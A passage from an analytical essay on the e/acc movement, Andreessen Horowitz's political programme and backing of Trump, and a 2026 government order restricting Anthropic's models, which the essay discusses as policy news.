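Andreessen, too, criticizes people as well as ideas. He writes that people "captured" by the ideas he opposes suffer from *ressentiment*, Nietzsche's term for a bitterness that distorts a person's values. In the June essay he argues that some AI builders exaggerate the danger to make their work seem more important, that some safety experts receive salaries "to be doomers", and that the movement as a whole has become an apocalyptic cult. He admits there that it isn't enough to "impugn their motives". He says he questions the doomers' motives only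 because he finds their position so extreme, and he accuses them of already calling for violence.

Motives matter when the public has to take an expert's word, and a safety researcher whose salary depends on alarm deserves some suspicion. But motives don't settle whether a claim is true. If a paid surveyor reports that a house has a cracked foundation, the buyer should look at the foundation. The same reasoning applies to Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, and to Verdon, who sells AI chips.

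Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a reply to the June essay, accuses Andreessen of "psychoanalyzing" his critics and says his only argument about the danger is that AI doesn't want anything. The reply overlooks his demand for a testable hypothesis, but it is right that this part of the essay is more about his critics than about the danger. Point Nine is also a venture capital firm, so a financial interest in start-ups evidently doesn't determine an investor's view of AI risk.

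Verdon judges doomers' motives more generously than Andreessen does. When Hsu said that most doomers mean well, Verdon agreed, and he called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a good person. He is more suspicious of the doomers' bosses and of power-seekers who might take over what well-meaning people build.

He also has a different psychological argument, based on "hyperstition", the idea that a belief can help make itself true. He says people who dwell on AI doom make it more likely, and that the doomers' vivid picture of human-level AI encouraged the big AI companies to build it. The second claim may be partly true, but engineers also prevent plane crashes by thinking about them in detail.

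### Speed and direction

Vitalik Buterin (2023), in *My techno-optimism*, accepted much of Andreessen's case but still disagreed with him. Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, published this reply to the manifesto on 27 November 2023. He thinks that even a decade of delay in technology has "incredibly high" costs. His evidence is a chart of life expectancy over the past century, in which two world wars appear as dips in a huge rise.

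Buterin objects that direction matters as well as speed. Some technologies improve the world much more reliably than others, and some protect people from the harm that others do. He argues that people have to choose these deliberately, because profit-maximising companies will not arrive at them automatically. He calls his alternative "d/acc", where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. He also thinks AI calls for unusual care.

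Buterin also ran informal polls asking whether, if a technology were too dangerous for everyone to have, people would prefer that one body monopolise it or that everyone wait ten years. Large majorities chose to wait, across three platforms and three possible monopolists. The respondents were not a random sample, but the result shows that someone can want a delay because they distrust concentrated power.

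Andreessen had already accepted part of this. In the June essay he called for "major efforts" to use AI in cyberdefence and biological defence, which means choosing which uses of technology to promote. But he has more faith in profit than Buterin does. In the manifesto he cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create, while the rest goes to society. That is a good reason to welcome innovation in general, but it doesn't show that every profitable technology is good, because a company can profit from a product that harms people who never bought it.

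Verdon's views on variance suggest a different reply to Buterin. Verdon thinks nobody can know in advance which branches of technology will matter, so a society should explore as many as it can. This is a strong argument against banning whole lines of research, but a much weaker one against spending more on vaccines or computer security, because that spending leaves every other line of research open.

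## How far did the firm itself adopt the label?

Marc Andreessen put the "e/acc" tag on his own profile, but he runs Andreessen Horowitz with a co-founder and many other partners, and working with him doesn't make them part of the movement. The firm's publications, the other partners' actions and the firm's spending are better evidence of how far it adopted the label.

### On the firm's website

Andreessen published the manifesto on the firm's official site, as 404 Media noted at the time, and then discussed it with Horowitz on a podcast. In StationLM's transcript, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, Horowitz tells listeners to be careful when somebody finds a problem with a new technology and concludes that "we have to stop" it. He also says that people can't succeed with a new technology unless they believe they can, which is close to Verdon's idea that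 believing something helps make it true. Horowitz evidently shares much of the manifesto's outlook. But Andreessen never uses the term "e/acc" in the manifesto, so Horowitz could agree with all of it without adopting the label.

The term appeared on the firm's site in August 2025, in the description of Andreessen's Hermitix interview. The description is friendly, but it only summarizes the conversation, so it does not show that the firm adopted the label.

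In the footer of the page with Andreessen and Ellis, the firm states that the views in its posts, podcasts and videos belong to the "individual a16z personnel" and are not its own. This is weak evidence that the firm rejects e/acc, because the footer is legal text from an investment adviser registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Much of the rest warns readers not to treat a podcast as investment advice, and the firm prints the same paragraphs under an interview about productivity and data centres. Taken literally, the footer would mean that the founders never speak for the firm on its podcasts, even when they explain its politics. The firm has not formally endorsed e/acc, but it has endorsed very little if its founders' statements on podcasts don't count.

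The other partners have only weak links to the movement. Erik Torenberg, who now hosts podcasts for the firm, co-hosted Moment of Zen, the podcast on which Jezos and bayeslord debated AI safety in March 2023. So one of the firm's partners knew the founders early and thought them worth hosting, though podcast hosts interview plenty of people they disagree with. Martin Casado recorded the conversation about Andreessen's June 2023 essay, but its subject was AI risk rather than e/acc. The Irish Times report on the profile tag named Andreessen and Garry Tan, who works for Y Combinator. There appears to be no record of the firm investing in Verdon's start-up, Extropic, though an investment would be a stronger link to e/acc than any of these.

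### "Little Tech"

The founders gave the firm's political programme a different name from e/acc. *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024), published on 5 July 2024, describes "our political efforts as a firm". "Little Tech" is their term for start-ups, as opposed to the Big Tech companies that already dominate their markets. They call bad government policy the greatest threat to start-ups, and promise to support politicians who help start-ups, oppose those who don't, and work with the undecided, whatever their party.

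Some of the argument repeats what Andreessen had told Jezos and bayeslord sixteen months earlier. He had complained of stagnation since the 1970s, and the two founders write that productivity is growing more slowly than it did before the 1970s, despite fifty years of computers and the internet. They also repeat his warning about big companies and regulation. A successful start-up, they argue, grows into an incumbent and then shuts out newcomers by getting the government to write rules they can't meet, which economists call regulatory capture.

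Andreessen and Horowitz want growth for a different reason than the founders of e/acc do. *The Little Tech Agenda* is about America. It argues that technology pays for the economy and the military, that the military protects technology and the economy, and that the right policies could bring a "Second American Century". The founders of e/acc measure success by the energy that a civilisation captures, and they have no preference between species, let alone between countries. Andreessen and Horowitz also give "long term government investment in scientific research" some of the credit for America's lead. That is hard to reconcile with Andreessen's claim in the manifesto nine months earlier that the centre "knows nothing".

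The firm has continued to use this vocabulary. In its essay *The Precautionary Empire*, a16z says it built its political programme "to stand up for builders and innovators". Verdon had wanted an ideology in which builders are heroes, and Andreessen had blamed the precautionary principle for the fate of nuclear power, so the firm shared both ideas with e/acc. But politicians can talk about builders without having to explain e/acc's ideas about thermodynamics.

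The firm also uses the name "American Dynamism", for a fund led by the partner David Ulevitch. Semafor's *Tech CEOs need to leave their ‘God complex’ behind* places the fund at the center of Silicon Valley's "America-First shift". Ulevitch sits on the board of Flock Safety, which makes cameras that read licence plates. He described to Semafor, with apparent sympathy, people who trust elected leaders to make the laws and want public servants to have the best equipment. Bayeslord had traced part of e/acc's origin to the fear of a "global panopticon". A town's cameras fall far short of that, but someone with bayeslord's fear would probably be more wary of them than Ulevitch is. Unlike e/acc's founders, at least one part of the firm sees the state as a customer and a partner.

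The firm has put a lot of money behind its programme. It gave $50 million of the $200 million with which the AI industry launched the political action committee Leading the Future in 2025, according to *Andreessen Horowitz*, an essay from the blog Astral Codex Ten. *Andreessen Horowitz Faces Backlash Over Political Donations Targeting AI Regulation* (Miller, 2026) reports that John O'Farrell, the firm's first general partner, criticised the firm for funding committees that try to defeat candidates who want stricter AI rules.

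Both an e/acc supporter and an investor who owned shares in AI companies but had never heard of e/acc would welcome that spending, so it is good evidence of what the firm wants but poor evidence of its reasons.

### Backing Trump

Later in July 2024, Andreessen and Horowitz explained on a podcast why they were supporting Donald Trump for president. They complained about the Biden administration's policies on cryptocurrency and antitrust as well as AI.

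Biden's officials negotiated an agreement that let a new government institute test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models early. Techdirt's *Trump’s AI Oversight Plan Is Everything VCs Claimed To Hate* describes the tests as voluntary and fairly light. Andreessen suggested that Biden's approach to AI would bring "tyranny far beyond anything even imagined by the Communists and Fascists" of the last century. He had made the same slippery slope argument in milder terms in his June 2023 essay.

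Horowitz made a more moderate case, which Mike Masnick quotes at length in Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*. Over dinner, Trump had told the two investors that AI was "very scary" but that America had to win, because it would be very bad if China did. Horowitz thought this was "basically true". He said the government should regulate AI only after something happened that needed regulation. He compared Biden's approach to outlawing cars because somebody might one day build one that went 500 miles an hour and couldn't be controlled.

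Very little of this is e/acc. Horowitz praised a candidate who found AI frightening, and he wanted faster development mainly because of a rival country. His rule on regulation is close to Verdon's present view that AI should not be regulated until people understand it. But the rule commits him to accepting restrictions once a real danger appears, and less than two years later the government announced that one had appeared.

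### The order against Anthropic

Trump revoked Biden's policy on AI safety reviews on his first day back in office. By June 2026 he had signed his own order on testing the most advanced models. Dean Ball, who wrote the administration's original AI policy, argued that the supposedly voluntary testing programme was really a compulsory licence, and that nobody, including the government, knew what a company had to do to get one.

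On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the German broadcaster DW, the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and officials had found weaknesses that could let people misuse the technology. Anthropic didn't know which of its customers were foreign, so it shut off access for everyone.

The officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets a model past its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, had found it. Anthropic replied that the method had turned up only a few minor software flaws, which were already known and which other public models could also find. Katie Moussouris, who runs the cybersecurity firm Luta Security, read the researchers' report. In Techdirt's *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models*,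 she calls the order "a complete overreaction" because the information would help network defenders more than attackers. The government published no evidence to the contrary, though it may have had secret evidence. It was already in a dispute with Anthropic over limits the company wanted on military use of its models.

OpenAI faced a milder version of the same treatment. According to Ball, it limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies at the government's request.

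The restrictions on Anthropic lasted eighteen days. In late June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter letting the company offer Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). He lifted the controls altogether on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them before they caused harm. Lutnick wrote on X that his officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

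Trump's officials had taken a model away from its users overnight. This was a much clearer case of the government control of AI that some people had feared in 2024 than anything done under Biden, whose officials had asked to test models.

### The charge of silence

404 Media mocked the tech industry's accelerationists for helping to elect a "decel president". Masnick wrote on 29 June that there had been "crickets from Marc and Ben", and that he could find no public sign that either man regretted backing Trump.

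Part of the criticism concerns people outside the firm. The most prominent investor to defend the order was David Sacks, a friend of the firm but not a partner, who had recently left his job as Trump's AI adviser. He accused Anthropic of putting its consumer model ahead of safety, although he had once complained that Biden's far weaker order "hamstrung" American companies. On 16 July, two weeks after the controls ended, the firm released *Replay 2025* (Horowitz, Andreessen and colleagues, 2026), a replay of a conversation with Sacks from the previous year about "permissionless innovation" and other topics. Because the replay was part of a summer series, it shows little more than that the friendship survived.

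Around the time of Trump's order, Andreessen posted a long satire on X that set the case for regulating AI beside the case against. Coinlive, relaying a report by Odaily, said he reached no single conclusion, but that probably takes him too literally. In the half that favours regulation, he looks forward to a "large-scale compliance industry", which is almost certainly a joke coming from Andreessen. In the other half, he suggests that regulators like today's would have banned the horse-drawn carriage. The post reads as an attack on AI regulation in general, but nothing in Coinlive's summary connects it to the order.

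He also gave an interview to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, on 25 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026) covered export controls among many other subjects, and the firm reposted it on the day Masnick's article appeared. "Export controls" could mean the order against Anthropic or, just as easily, the older restrictions on selling chips to China. According to the firm's description, Andreessen blames regulation and policy for many of the biggest barriers to progress. The description does not mention Anthropic or Trump. Masnick's "crickets" is too strong if it means that Andreessen stopped talking about AI policy. Masnick's narrower claim, that neither founder had publicly expressed regret, fits what Andreessen is known to have said that month.

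One possible reason for this restraint, suggested by Masnick, is that the founders cared about access all along. On the 2024 podcast they complained that they had tried and failed to meet Biden, and that Gary Gensler, the chief securities regulator, had ignored at least half a dozen requests, whereas Trump had a three-hour dinner with them. But they also mentioned meeting Biden's chief of staff, national security adviser and commerce secretary, so his administration had hardly shut them out. And as the largest investors in cryptocurrency, by their own description, they had an obvious reason to want Gensler gone.

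By 2026 Andreessen held two roles that gave him reason to be careful about what he said in public. According to CSIS's *Beyond P(doom)* (2026), he sits on PCAST, a panel that advises Trump on science and technology. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported that Sacks had joined the same panel and described accelerationists as losing influence in the administration. An adviser in that position may keep most objections private. Andreessen is also on the board of Meta, which by some accounts was the only leading American developer still refusing to let the government vet its models in advance.

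The "Little Tech" programme provides another excuse, but a weak one. Andreessen and Horowitz had promised to stay out of political fights that weren't directly relevant to start-ups, and Anthropic is one of the largest AI companies in the world. But any start-up that relied on Fable lost it as suddenly as everyone else.

E/acc has no such exemption for large companies. Its founders object to central control of AI whoever the target is, so a firm that had adopted their doctrine along with their label would have had every reason to protest. Verdon might still have found this a hard case, because the government had stopped the company he feared might be close to building a "singleton".
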